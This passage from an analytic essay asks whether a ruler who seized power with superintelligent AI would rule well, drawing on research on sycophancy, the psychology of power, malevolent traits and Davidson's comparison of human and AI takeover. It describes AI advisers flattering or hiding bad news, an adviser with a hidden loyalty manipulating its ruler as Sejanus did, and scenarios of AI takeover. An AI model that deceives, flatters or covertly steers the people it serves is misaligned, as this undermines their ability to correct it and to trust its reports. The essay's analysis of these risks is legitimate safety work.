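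An AI adviser could have caught both frauds easily. A region that slaughters its breeding cows won't have calves the next year, and no field has ever produced 450 tons of rice per hectare. Analysts can now estimate crops from satellite images without relying on local officials. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?* (2022), Luis Martínez compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of light at night and estimated that autocracies overstate their annual growth by about 35%. A ruler's AI could make thousands of such comparisons every day and adjust each village's quota as the harvest came in.

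An AI adviser would lack the usual reasons to lie. A Chinese official who reported a bad harvest could lose his career or his freedom, but an AI system has no career and no family to protect. If it is reliably loyal, the ruler also avoids Egorov and Sonin's trade-off between loyalty and competence, because his adviser can be both brilliant and impossible to bribe. If its loyalty is doubtful, the trade-off is worse than with human advisers, since a superintelligence would be extremely good at choosing when to betray him.

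People would still build and maintain the adviser, and they might be afraid of the ruler. If the adviser reported that the ruler's favorite project was failing, its engineers could be in as much trouble as an official who said the same thing. The simplest way for them to stay safe would be to train it to soften bad news.

### Learning from censored data

Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts argue in *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023) that AI learns about a society from what people write and do, and that people in a repressive society write and do what is safe. In an earlier study, they trained one version of a language program on Baidu Baike, a censored Chinese encyclopedia, and another on Chinese-language Wikipedia, which China blocks. The two versions linked words such as "democracy" and "freedom" with very different adjectives. A ruler who trained his AI adviser on censored text would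 get his own propaganda back as if it were an independent opinion.

A ruler could try to get around self-censorship by reading people's private messages, but people who know that he reads them will start censoring those too. Better surveillance can show him what people do, and to some extent help him predict who will rebel, without showing him what they would say if they felt safe.

Another difficulty, described by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace in *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), is that a government acts on its mistaken beliefs and its actions produce data that seem to confirm them. Suppose a regime believes that a minority is dangerous and sends most of its police to that minority's districts. The police record more offenses there because that is where they are looking. An AI system trained on those records rates the minority as more dangerous, and the regime sends more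 police. In a democracy, journalists, courts and voters can sometimes point out the mistake.

These arguments are strongest against software that finds patterns in whatever data it receives. A more capable system could notice that arrests depend on where the police patrol, and recommend testing this by sending patrols elsewhere. A superintelligence would presumably notice such things easily. The ruler would still have to allow the test, which might show that he had imprisoned thousands of people for nothing.

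### Experiments on AI flattery

Today's AI systems are often *sycophantic*, telling people what they want to hear instead of what is true, even when nobody asks them to. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model praised users for almost anything. The company explained that it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional training signal. Some testers had felt that something was wrong, but OpenAI released the update because the users who tried it seemed to like it.

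In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues gave 11 leading models accounts of things people had done and compared the models' answers with human ones. The models endorsed the person's actions about 50% more often than humans did. One set of accounts came from an internet forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum's users had decided that they were, the models still sided with them 51% of the time.

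Cheng and colleagues then ran experiments with 1,604 people, some of whom discussed a real conflict in their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering version became more convinced they were right and less willing to apologize or repair the relationship. They also trusted it more, rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

Politics seems to work similarly. In *Sycophantic AI Increases Attitude Extremity and Overconfidence* (2025), Steve Rathje and colleagues had 3,285 people talk to chatbots about political topics. Short conversations with a chatbot that agreed with them made their views more extreme and more certain, while a chatbot that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the chatbot that agreed with them and thought it was unbiased, but they saw the one that challenged them as very biased.

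An adviser can mislead someone without lying. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), Rafael Batista and Thomas Griffiths asked 557 people to work out a hidden rule about sets of three numbers with an AI's help. If the rule is "any even numbers" and someone guesses "even numbers that go up by two", an AI that offers 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24 is giving correct examples, but they only make the person surer of the wrong answer. People did about as badly with an ordinary model as with one instructed to flatter them. Those who saw examples drawn at random from the true rule found it five times as often. Similarly, a ruler who asked whether his farm policy was working could get an accurate list of thriving villages and learn nothing about the others.

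The participants in these experiments were ordinary people who had short conversations with models far weaker than a superintelligence. A ruler has more at stake and could pay for the best advice available, but he is also likely to be more used to people agreeing with him.

### Whether a ruler would have to ask for flattery

Herd accepts that current models flatter people, but expects this to stop before AI can take over the world. Inventing weapons and planning strategy require a system to separate truth from imagination, so he thinks a superintelligence that flattered people without knowing it would be a weak one. A ruler who wanted flattery would have to ask for it and would remember having asked, unlike someone who deceives himself without noticing. Herd thinks people strong enough to seize power are unlikely to do something so weak.

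A superintelligence would probably know the truth, but it might not tell the ruler. Larionov knew how many cows he had and still misled his superiors. An AI trained to win approval could likewise know about a famine and hide it because the ruler prefers good news. More intelligence would make it better at predicting what he wants to hear. To prevent this, developers would have to reward honesty even when it annoys the person they are trying to please.

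A ruler could end up with a flattering AI without ever making a shameful request for flattery that he would remember. He could tell the AI to be more constructive, or try several versions and keep the one he enjoys talking to. If he is like the people in Rathje's experiments, he will believe he has chosen the least biased version. His staff could also adjust the AI without telling him.

cousin_it expects rulers to demand a machine that always agrees with them, and gives the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as evidence. This is weak evidence about flattery, since a government can want an AI that carries out every lawful order and still want accurate intelligence from it. Even very vain rulers want to know whether their missiles work.

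A ruler might therefore get honest answers about weapons and power stations but flattering ones about himself and his policies. Rivals would limit the flattery during the transition, because a ruler who misjudged them could lose power. Under settled rule, he could be wrong for decades without suffering for it. He could also hear bad news safely, and Herd relies on this. But Mao was in little danger from hungry peasants in 1959 and still wouldn't listen to Peng. He may have feared for his authority in the party, which a completely secure ruler wouldn't need to do, or he may simply have hated being wrong.

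### Rulers who become their adviser's puppet

The historian Yuval Noah Harari warns in *Nexus* (2024) that an AI adviser could end up ruling the dictator it serves. He compares it to Sejanus, who commanded the emperor Tiberius's guard. After Tiberius withdrew to the island of Capri, Sejanus controlled the news that reached him from Rome. Harari argues that an AI could take power more easily in a dictatorship than in a democracy, because it would have to manipulate only one person, who is probably suspicious of everyone else.

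He imagines a security system that wakes a dictator at night to tell him that his defense minister is planning a coup, and asks permission to kill the minister. If the dictator refuses and the warning is true, he may be dead by morning. If he always agrees to such requests, the system decides who stays in his government.

An AI that reliably obeyed the ruler would not exploit this position, so Harari's warning applies to an adviser that has its own aims or secretly serves someone else. A company that had built a secret loyalty into the adviser, as in Forethought's scenarios, could govern a country through a president who believed he was making the decisions. We could then predict little about how people would live from whether the president was kind or cruel.

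To escape Sejanus's influence, Tiberius needed a source of information that Sejanus didn't control. According to the ancient historian Josephus, his sister-in-law Antonia sent a trusted slave with a letter warning him about Sejanus, and Tiberius had Sejanus executed in the year 31. A modern ruler could keep an independent source by consulting AI systems from different developers and comparing their answers. He could also listen to people, though they will only act as a check if they can tell him that his favorite adviser is lying and not be punished for it. Comparing copies of a single model would be much less useful, because they could all share the same hidden loyalty.

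## Whether power changes those who hold it

Good advice is of little use to a ruler who has stopped caring about other people. The British historian Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that "power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely." If he was right, AI-empowered rulers might become worse than any in the past, because they would have more power than anyone before them. Herd thinks rulers whose power was secure would instead become better people.

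Research in psychology bears on three hypotheses:

- *Power corrupts.* Having power over others makes most people more selfish, and more power makes them worse.
- *Power reveals.* Power frees people to do what they already wanted to do, so kind people do more good and selfish people do more harm.
- *Insecurity corrupts.* Powerful people behave badly because they are afraid of losing their power, so they would behave better if they were safe.

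The biographer Robert Caro argues that power reveals what people wanted to do all along. Lyndon Johnson voted against every civil rights bill during his first twenty years in Congress, then pushed through the Civil Rights Act of 1964 as president. Caro thinks Johnson had always wanted to help poor and nonwhite Americans. But Johnson's incentives had also changed, because he needed the votes of white Texans while he was in Congress and votes from the whole country as president.

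People in power can also behave worse without becoming worse people, because they begin to benefit from bad behavior. A ruler who behaved badly for this reason might stop once machines gave him everything he wanted, but he might continue if power had changed his character.

### How power could weaken restraint

The most influential theory comes from the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson, who published it in 2003. In their definition, which Brauer and Bourhis (2006) quote in *Social power*, people have power to the extent that they can affect others by giving or withholding resources or by punishing them. The theory runs as follows:

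1. Powerful people have plenty of rewards within reach, and few people can punish or stop them. Powerless people have to watch for threats.
2. Rewards encourage *approach*, going after what one wants. Threats encourage *inhibition*, holding back and checking for danger.
3. Powerful people therefore feel better, make quicker judgments and pay less attention to others, whose reactions matter less to them.
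4. They also act more on impulse and more in line with their own character.

According to Psych Safety's summary, *Power, Approach, and Inhibition*, powerful people interrupt and tease others more, take second helpings more readily and eat more messily. The summary also reports that US Supreme Court justices who wrote for a minority reasoned in more complex ways than those who wrote for a unanimous court.

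The theory combines two of the hypotheses. Under it, power makes people pay less attention to others, which is a kind of corruption, and leads them to act in line with their character, which reveals what was there before. Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, likewise write that power can change people profoundly and also frees them to express themselves.

But Keltner and his coauthors think that powerful people restrain themselves more when they have to answer to others or when their position is under threat. This is a problem for Herd, because a ruler with secure power would not have to answer to others or face such a threat.

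### Experiments on attention and selfishness

In *Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (2006), Adam Galinsky and colleagues asked 57 students to write about either a time they had power over someone or a time someone had power over them. Each student then drew a capital E on their forehead. Of the students who had written about having power, 33% drew an E that read correctly from their own point of view but backward to anyone facing them, compared with 12% of the others.

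Later studies have not replicated this result. FORRT's database of replications lists one attempt in its entry on *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*, from the large Many Labs 3 project of 2016, which found no evidence of the effect. Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the experiment in person and online and estimated an odds ratio of 0.85, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.33. A ratio of 1 would mean that power made no difference. Galinsky's percentages imply a ratio of about 3.6, or 0.28 with the groups reversed, and both are well outside the interval.

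Writing about a time when one had power may be a poor substitute for having it. Lammers, Dubois, Galinsky and colleagues (2017), in *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power*, argue that the effects of this method depend on how easily people remember such a time. Another popular method is to have people stand in an expansive "power pose". SPSP, a society of social psychologists, reports that in a 2015 replication the pose made people feel more powerful but did not increase their risk-taking or change their hormone levels.

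*Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, 2015) reports two experiments that gave people real power over other people's money. In the first, 162 students at a Swiss business school each decided how much they and their followers would earn. The followers sat in the same room, but nobody knew who was leading whom. By default, a leader earned slightly more than a follower. The leader could give up 10 points to give followers more, or gain 50 points at a cost to followers of 60. Some leaders could also gain 150 points at a cost to followers of 180.

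Leaders were more likely to choose a harmful option when they had more followers or more options:

| Estimated chance of a harmful choice | Three options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| One follower | 39% | 59% |
| Three followers | 61% | 78% |

Before the second experiment, students said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the harmful option. Then 168 of them led for fifteen rounds. After five rounds, 72 of these leaders gained two more followers, and after ten they also gained the more lucrative harmful option. Among leaders who had rejected the harmful option before the experiment, 19% of those who gained power never harmed followers in the last ten rounds, compared with 47% of those who gained no power.

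This is good evidence that people with more power over others do them more harm for money, even against their own stated standards. It is weaker evidence that power changes character, because the temptation grew too. When leaders gained followers, the estimated chance that they would choose a harmful option in all five rounds of a stage rose only from 20% to 25%. It rose to 39% when they could make three times as much money by doing so. With three followers, each follower also lost less from the original harmful option, which may have made it easier to justify. The experimenters never took the extra power away, so nobody knows whether the leaders would have returned to their old standards.

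*Does power corrupt the mind?* (Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, 2019) gives more direct evidence that power changes how people think. The researchers varied power in the same two ways, and leaders with more followers relied less on moral principles when they reasoned about moral issues. This supports the idea that power corrupts, but the study measured reasoning shortly after people gained power, not after years of holding it.

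### Whether good people resist

DeCelles, DeRue and colleagues (2012), in *Does power corrupt or enable?*, tested whether the effect of power depends on *moral identity*, or how important being a good person is to someone's self-image. In a survey of 173 working adults, feeling powerful was associated with more selfish behavior among people with a weak moral identity and less among people with a strong one.

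An experiment with 102 students gave a similar result. The students could take points for themselves from a shared pool. Those who had first written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points each. Among those who had instead written about having power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and those with a strong one took about 5.5. Power seemed to make students with a weak moral identity less aware of moral issues and those with a strong one more aware of them.

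If this is right, power makes some people better. But the experiment used the same kind of writing task as Galinsky's, and it needs an independent replication with people who hold real power. Bendahan and colleagues measured a related trait, honesty, and found that honest leaders harmed their followers less at first, but that gaining power made them worse by about as much as it did everyone else. This finding deserves more weight because the leaders had real power and earned $59 on average, so being honest cost them money. Honesty and moral identity are different traits, though, so the two findings could both be true.

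Testosterone may also affect how much power changes people. In Bendahan's second experiment, the effect of power was more than twice as strong in leaders with high testosterone as in those with low. Mead and colleagues (2018) found that power made people with high testosterone feel entitled to special treatment, but not people with low testosterone. According to the University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism*, they told each of the 206 participants that they had the best leadership score but made only half of them the boss, so the praise alone can't explain the effect of power. Power apparently corrupts some people more than others, so a ruler's character before taking power matters even if power does change people.

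### Why the Stanford prison experiment proves little

The Stanford prison experiment is the most famous evidence that power corrupts, but it is also some of the weakest. In August 1971 the psychologist Philip Zimbardo randomly assigned male students to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison in a university basement. Several guards humiliated the prisoners, and Zimbardo ended the experiment after six days instead of the planned two weeks. He concluded that the situation had made ordinary young men cruel.

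Thibault Le Texier studied the archives and interviewed participants for *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment* (2019). He found that the experimenters had told the guards what kind of atmosphere to create and supplied many of the rules and punishments. The guards thought they were helping to run an experiment on the prisoners and didn't know that Zimbardo was studying them too. In one recording, the student who played the warden urges a reluctant guard to be tougher. Zimbardo replied that nobody had told the guards to be as cruel as some of them were. That is a fair point about the worst guards, but it doesn't answer the evidence against his general conclusion.

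The psychologists Stephen Reicher and Alexander Haslam later set up a mock prison for BBC television and didn't coach the guards. These guards were reluctant to use their power, and the prisoners eventually overthrew them. The Stanford guards' behavior may therefore reflect obedience, like that of Milgram's volunteers, more than the effects of power. An AI-empowered ruler would have no one above him urging him to be tougher.

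### Whether insecurity does the damage

Herd's explanation holds only if the fear of losing power puts rulers under stress and this stress makes them treat people worse. Some evidence supports both claims.

In *Unstable power threatens the powerful and challenges the powerless* (2015), Scheepers, Röell and Ellemers told 80 students that they would design a house with a partner, as either chief designer or assistant. Some expected to keep their role, while others heard that the roles might change halfway through. Each student then gave a short speech while the researchers measured their heart activity and blood pressure. Chief designers who might lose their position showed more signs of feeling threatened. Scheepers and colleagues cite similar research on other primates, which found that low-ranking animals are the most stressed when the hierarchy is stable and high-ranking ones are when it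 is unstable.

In *The Essential Tension Between Leadership and Power* (2010), Jon Maner and Nicole Mead report five experiments in which leaders could help their group or protect their own position. Most leaders helped the group. But when leaders who enjoyed dominating others risked losing their position, they withheld useful information and kept the group's most skilled members from having influence. Leaders with little desire to dominate didn't do this, and neither did those who wanted to dominate but whose position was safe.

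This is the best experimental support for Herd, because the leaders harmed the group to keep their power, and a ruler who couldn't lose power would have no reason to do that. However, even insecure leaders stopped harming their group when it competed with another group. Competition made them more useful to their followers, but according to Herd it should make rulers worse. A sole ruler of the world would face no rival group, so he would lack that reason to value his followers.

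In *When the Boss Feels Inadequate* (2009), Nathanael Fast and Serena Chen found across four studies that people with power were more aggressive if they also felt incompetent. In one study, participants chose how loud a noise a stranger would hear after each mistake, and those who had recalled both having power and being incompetent chose louder noises. The aggression disappeared when Fast and Chen boosted people's sense of their own worth.

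These studies compare secure or confident people with insecure ones on a single occasion. They suggest that security prevents some harm, but they can't show that people become kinder than they were before they had power, which is what Herd's word "purifies" implies. Security can also make people bolder. Scheepers and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with stable power took more risks, while those who might lose their power became more cautious. A secure ruler may be less afraid of his subjects but also less careful about how he treats them.

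Bendahan's leaders are harder for Herd to explain. Their followers couldn't replace them or retaliate, and nobody knew who they were, so their power was completely secure for as long as the experiment lasted. They still did more harm as their power grew. Herd could reasonably answer that they did it for money, which a ruler with superintelligent AI would no longer need to take from anyone. But then his prediction depends on abundance as well as security, and on the ruler not wanting something that only other people can give him.

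### From an hour in the laboratory to decades in power

Leaders in laboratory experiments have power over small amounts of a few strangers' money, usually for less than an hour. A small change in their behavior over that time could grow into a large one over decades, or it could fade as the novelty wears off. Because the researchers chose the leaders at random, ambition can't explain why they behaved differently from people without power, whereas in a biography it could. But random selection also makes them unlike real rulers, most of whom wanted power before they had it.

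Evidence from long-serving autocrats covers a more relevant period. They tend to torture more the longer they stay in office, but this may be because their coalitions change, and none of them was ever fully secure. Herd's claim is about decades of complete safety, which neither kind of evidence covers.

Herd believes that happy, fulfilled people almost never abuse those in their power, and that a ruler could become happy by asking his AI how. One reader of the debate replied that people usually grow morally because difficulties force them to. The reader imagined a three-year-old who gets whatever they ask for and faces only the challenges they request. Such a child probably wouldn't grow into a good adult, and a ruler who has everything might stop developing too. The comparison is exaggerated, since an adult ruler already has a conscience and some experience of other people's needs. But Herd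 still has to explain why comfort would improve a ruler instead of leaving him as he was.

Physical safety doesn't satisfy the wish for admiration either. Fast and Chen's participants were in no danger, but they became aggressive when they felt inadequate. Fast, Halevy and Galinsky (2012), in *The Destructive Nature of Power Without Status*, put some people in a role that others looked down on and gave them power over a partner. These people chose more demeaning tasks for the partner, such as barking like a dog, than people who had both power and respect. A ruler with a robot army can force people to obey him but not to respect him. He might also feel inadequate beside an AI that does everything better. Praise could calm him, as it calmed Fast and Chen's participants, but then his good behavior might depend on flattery.

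Ordinary leaders also have people around them who can make them behave. Keltner and colleagues (2008) describe power as reciprocal, because groups tend to give it to people who serve the group's interests and restrain those who don't. Colleagues can refuse to cooperate with a leader who ignores them, and friends can stop visiting. Herd expects that even an all-powerful ruler would hear people call him a tyrant and would probably ask his AI whether they had a point. But unlike an ordinary leader, he could ignore the answer without consequence.

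There is little research on how much equals correct the behavior of leaders. Feenstra and colleagues point out that psychologists have mostly studied how powerful people treat subordinates, or people in general, and know little about how powerful people treat each other. If equals do much to keep leaders decent, even a ruler who took power with good intentions could get worse once he had no equals left.

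## Who would come to hold such power

Herd bases his optimism on what most people are like, but most people never try to take over a country. Those who try and succeed may be much worse than average.

### Malevolent traits

Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, describe the people who worry them most by four traits:

- *Machiavellianism*: manipulating and deceiving others for one's own benefit, with little regard for morality;
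- *narcissism*: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a constant need for admiration;
- *psychopathy*: boldness, callousness and impulsiveness, with little empathy or guilt;
- *sadism*: taking pleasure in other people's pain.

These *malevolent traits* tend to occur together, and some psychologists think they have a common core. People have these traits to different degrees. Many flatter their boss or enjoy a political opponent's embarrassment, but very few would enjoy watching torture. The traits seem fairly stable over a lifetime, and there is no established treatment for them.

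The argument runs as follows:

1. People with strong malevolent traits want power more than others do, because Machiavellianism and narcissism often involve an obsession with power or fame.
2. They may also be better at winning it, especially in unstable countries, where anyone reluctant to betray or kill is at a disadvantage.
3. Other people often fail to recognize them. Churchill remarked that Neville Chamberlain had been wrong to trust Hitler, but that he didn't think he himself was wrong about Stalin.
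4. Once in power, they do more harm than other rulers would.
5. A sadistic dictator with loyal AI and no rivals would have nobody left to restrain him.

The evidence for the fourth step comes mainly from dictators such as Hitler, Stalin and Mao. According to Althaus and Baumann, Stalin gave detailed instructions on how to torture his victims, and Mao enjoyed watching torture. But it is hard to diagnose people after their death, and some of the stories depend on a single witness. For example, Albert Speer said Hitler repeatedly watched a film of the hanging of men who had plotted to kill him, but Speer had been one of Hitler's ministers and had reason to distance himself from Hitler. Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that historians may look harder for signs of malevolence in leaders who did great harm.

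Some cruelty also has a practical explanation. Dictators often purge their officers to prevent coups, and a ruler of ordinary temperament might do the same if he expected to die otherwise. Fear of a coup explains much less of a ruler's violence against people who posed no threat to him.

Althaus and Baumann point out that Khrushchev and Gorbachev broadly shared Stalin's ideology but did far less harm. This suggests that personality matters, though the Soviet Union had also changed by the time they led it.

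### How selection enlarges a small minority

Suppose that 1% of people have strong malevolent traits and that they are 30 times as likely as anyone else to seek and win great power. In a population of 100,000, 1,000 people have the traits and 99,000 don't. If one in every 1,000 people without the traits reaches power, 99 of them do, along with 30 of the 1,000 who have the traits. People with the traits would then be 1% of the population but about 23% of those in power (30 of 129).

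In general, if a fraction *p* of people have the traits and they are *k* times as likely to reach power, their share of those in power is

*pk* / (*pk* + 1 − *p*).

The result depends heavily on *k*:

| How many times as likely to reach power (*k*) | Share of power-holders with the traits |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 3 | 3% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 30 | 23% |
| 100 | 50% |

Althaus and Baumann note that a hereditary monarch, or a ruler chosen by lottery, is as likely to be malevolent as anyone else, so *k* is 1. A good selection process could lower *k* below 1. If 1% of people would be truly horrible rulers, Herd's estimate of 1–10% implies a *k* between 1 and 11.

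### What studies of leaders show

The best evidence on how often psychopathic people become leaders is *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Credé, 2019), which combined results from 92 samples. People with psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective as leaders. The link with becoming a leader was weakly positive for men and close to zero for women. Landay and colleagues concluded that concern about psychopaths in charge of companies "may be overblown".

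But an effect that is weak across ordinary leaders could be stronger at the very top. Suppose psychopathic tendencies and the capacity to rise both follow bell curves and have a weak correlation of 0.1. The most psychopathic 1% of people would then be about one and a half times as likely as others to be among the 10% who rise highest, and more than three times as likely to be the one person in a million at the very top. With a correlation of 0.3, they would be more than 20 times as likely to reach the very top.

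This calculation assumes that the advantage keeps growing as the trait gets stronger. Landay and colleagues found signs that it doesn't, and in an article for SPSP, Landay and Harms suggest that moderate psychopathic tendencies may be best for effective leadership. Boldness helps a leader make hard decisions, but recklessness and nastiness put people off.

The average may also be misleading about the most dangerous people. Common measures of psychopathy include impulsiveness, which gets people fired or arrested. Althaus and Baumann worry most about callous people with enough self-control to hide what they are like. Such people might rise more easily than the typical psychopath in these studies, though this is hard to test if they hide it well.

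Running a company or a government is also only a step towards seizing power. Suppose people with malevolent traits are 3 times as likely as others to reach a position from which they could take over and, once there, 10 times as likely to try and succeed. They would then be 30 times as likely to seize power. The small effects that Landay and colleagues found are evidence about the first number, but almost none about the second. Althaus and Baumann cite research linking malevolent traits to a greater willingness to use political violence, so the second number is probably above 1, but nobody has a good estimate of it.

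Elections may favor some of these traits too. Nai studied 122 candidates in 55 national elections and found that those whom experts rated higher in psychopathy, conscientiousness or openness to new experience did better. *Narcissism and Leadership*, which combined earlier studies, reported that narcissists are no better at leading but are more likely to become leaders because they are outgoing. If so, narcissism might help less in a takeover that depended on machines, since the plotter would need to win over fewer people.

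### Rating autocrats from a distance

Few autocrats would sit down for a personality test, so researchers ask experts about them instead. Nai and Toros (2020), in *The peculiar personality of strongmen*, used ratings by more than 1,800 scholars of 157 candidates in 81 elections between 2016 and 2019. They classed 14 of the candidates as having autocratic tendencies, including Vladimir Putin, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, Narendra Modi and Donald Trump. The experts scored each trait from 0 to 4:

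| Average rating | The 14 autocrats | Other right-wing candidates | All other candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 3.05 | 2.55 | 2.15 |
| Narcissism | 3.39 | 2.99 | 2.77 |
| Machiavellianism | 2.83 | 2.45 | 2.18 |

The autocrats scored worse on all three traits. When they are compared with other right-wing candidates, the differences shrink by roughly 35–45%, and the difference in Machiavellianism is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. That comparison matters because the experts leaned slightly to the left and may have judged politicians they disliked more harshly.

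A more basic problem is that the experts knew what these leaders had done. An expert who sees a president threaten journalists will probably rate him as callous, and Nai and Toros will probably class him as an autocrat for the same reason. They classified the leaders separately from the ratings, but both depend on the leaders' public reputations. The ratings may therefore describe how autocrats behave more than they explain why.

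The measurements are also rough. Experts rated each trait using only two questions, and each candidate had about six expert raters on average. All 14 autocrats had competed in elections, so the study leaves out the rulers of China and North Korea, who are more like an AI-empowered ruler in how little they need voters. A high score doesn't show that someone would be a tyrant. Emmanuel Macron scored above 3.5 for narcissism, the trait with the highest average across all 157 candidates.

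### Davidson's comparison of human and AI takeover

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) asks whether a person who used AI to take over the world would be worse than an AI that took over on its own. He expects future AI systems to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. Evolution and everyday life often reward people for selfishness, whereas developers try to reward AI only for good behavior and can watch it much more closely.

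Davidson argues that we have to compare the kind of person who would seize power with the kind of AI that would, not a random person with a random AI. If an AI took over, its developers must have failed badly at something, so its values are probably worse than those of AI systems in general. They could also be much worse, because we know less about the values future AI will have than about the range of human values.

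He thinks this counts against AI less than it first seems. Whether someone seizes power depends mostly on their willingness to break rules and override other people, and less on what they want to achieve. An AI takeover would show that developers had failed to make the AI accept human control, but they might still have given it fairly good values.

Taking over is also evidence of bad character, and Davidson expects the person to be self-obsessed, with several malevolent traits. He thinks people are more likely than AI to do harm out of sadism or revenge. He also expects a human ruler to make more disastrous mistakes than an AI would, unless the ruler followed AI advice. Overall, he leans toward thinking a human takeover would be worse than an AI takeover.

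He calls this a rough research note and raises serious objections to it himself. Developers increasingly train AI by rewarding it for completing tasks automatically, which favors productivity more than kindness. An AI trained mostly this way might use the world's resources for things of no value to people.

In *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, a LessWrong discussion of the note, one reader objected that an AI takeover was much more likely to kill everyone, since almost no competent person wants human extinction. Another replied that nobody has ever had enough power to test this, because past conquerors needed other people and so had practical reasons to treat some of them well. This reader suggested that a Hitler who could replace anyone with a machine might have killed more than 95% of humanity.

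The first reader answered that once people's physical needs are met, most of what they want comes from other people. A ruler might want love or want everyone to cower before him, but either way he would need people to be alive. That makes extinction less likely under a human ruler, but it gives little reassurance about how the survivors would live. The second reader also thought AI companions might satisfy such a ruler just as well.

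Davidson concedes an important point to the security view. People with malevolent traits often harm others because they gain from it, and a world leader with very advanced technology would have less reason to do so. Such a person might behave better once his power was secure.

This argument is more convincing for some traits than for others. A Machiavellian who already has everything he wants has little left to gain by deceiving people. A narcissist still needs admiration, which he might get by being generous or by forcing people to worship him. A sadist enjoys the harm itself, so security would only remove the risk of punishment.

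### Whether AI changes who wins

Most of this evidence comes from people who rose through organizations or politics. A commenter on LessWrong argues that an AI-enabled takeover might depend less on political maneuvering and a desire to dominate others, and more on technical foresight and an understanding of how much is at stake. Whoever took power this way could then be less malevolent than past dictators, and it is unclear whether they would be worse than the average person.

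People who take power with AI could plausibly have different skills from past rulers. Stalin spent years building alliances in his party and then betraying his allies, and someone with an army of loyal robots could skip most of that. But a technically minded person still has to decide to take power away from everyone else. If AI can plan and carry out the takeover, that willingness becomes more important relative to skill. Someone too impulsive to have survived in Stalin's party might succeed by following an AI's plan.

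Past plotters also had to recruit people, some of whom could refuse to work for someone they thought dangerous. A plotter who needs only machines doesn't face this check, though it was never reliable, because people often misjudge character.

The power might also fall to someone who already runs a laboratory or a government. If AI gradually made that person independent of everyone else, he would not have to win another contest. Voters, boards or investors would already have chosen him, for reasons that had little to do with how he would behave without constraints. The small effects in Landay's samples would then be a better guide than the biographies of Hitler and Stalin.

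But an incumbent could still give up some of the power, as George Washington did when he resigned his command in 1783. If decent leaders tend to share power and ruthless ones tend to keep it, those who end up with secure power will be worse than those who had the chance to get it. The difference would be smaller if some decent leaders also kept power because they feared what a rival would do with it.

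### Fanatics who are not malevolent

People can do enormous harm without malevolent traits. Maximilien Robespierre called for the abolition of the death penalty in 1791 and was known for living modestly and refusing bribes. Within three years he was a leader of the Terror, during which French courts sentenced about 17,000 people to death. He seems to have believed that the republic could survive only if its enemies died. France was also at war and facing revolts, so fear probably contributed too.

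Althaus and Baumann think extremist ideologies have probably affected history much more than leaders' personalities have. They focus on personality partly because many people already work against dangerous ideologies. The two dangers also overlap, since people with malevolent traits are more likely to hold extreme views. Althaus and Baumann think the traits mostly lead to the views, rather than the reverse, because personality changes less easily than belief.

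A fanatic may be harder to recognize than a sadist. He can be honest, generous to his friends and willing to die for his cause, and a test for malevolent traits might not detect any. Even if he doesn't crave power, he may seek it because he considers it his duty.

Fanatical beliefs may also be more common than strong malevolent traits, so people who hold them would need less of an advantage in gaining power to become common among rulers. If 10% of people held such beliefs and were 3 times as likely as others to gain power, they would make up 25% of rulers. The 10% is only an illustration, because the survey on eternal punishment measured only one such belief.

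Davidson's concession doesn't help much with fanatics. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* warns that they may consider it morally good to make wrongdoers suffer. If they count everyone who rejects their ideology as a wrongdoer, that could include most of humanity. A sadist might be satisfied with a few victims, but a fanatic who believes justice requires punishing all the guilty would have a reason to find every one of them.

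## Whether rulers would reconsider their values with AI help

A fanatic with secure power would be much less dangerous if he came to doubt his beliefs. Herd expects most rulers to reconsider their values over decades or centuries, and he thinks this will matter more in the long run than the values they start with. For this reconsideration to help, a ruler would have to choose to reflect, move toward better values as a result, and act on his conclusions. If each step had a 70% chance of happening once the earlier ones had, the chance of all three would be about 34%.

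### Whether a ruler would choose to reflect

Herd thinks people grow by facing criticism when they feel safe, and a secure ruler with an honest adviser could do this all his life, which might last centuries if AI extended it. Herd also doubts that many people could hold a grudge for centuries, or be content forever with an empty planet and a superyacht.

The reader who compared a comfortable ruler to a three-year-old whose every wish comes true doubts that the ruler would bother to reflect. Many people try entertainment or shopping before they examine their lives, and a superintelligence could supply distractions that never got boring. The child could wish to become wiser, but nothing would prompt them to, and the same might be true of a ruler.

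People often reconsider their values because others challenge them. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill argues that moral progress often depends on open debate, in which people have to defend their views against those who disagree. A dictator wouldn't have to defend his views, and could avoid ever meeting anyone who disagreed. A commenter on LessWrong doubts that such debate would survive even without a dictator, because AI designed to persuade might crowd out human argument. The commenter adds that a ruler who cared about his own moral progress could create new ways to encourage it, which may be true but wouldn't apply to a ruler who didn't care.

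A ruler might also want advice about everything except his values. Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill point out in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) that politicians choose advisers who broadly share their outlook, and ask them how to put it into practice, not whether it is wrong. A ruler could likewise ask his AI how best to serve his religion or his nation but forbid it to question either, so that he reflected only within limits he had set beforehand.

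### Where reflection would lead

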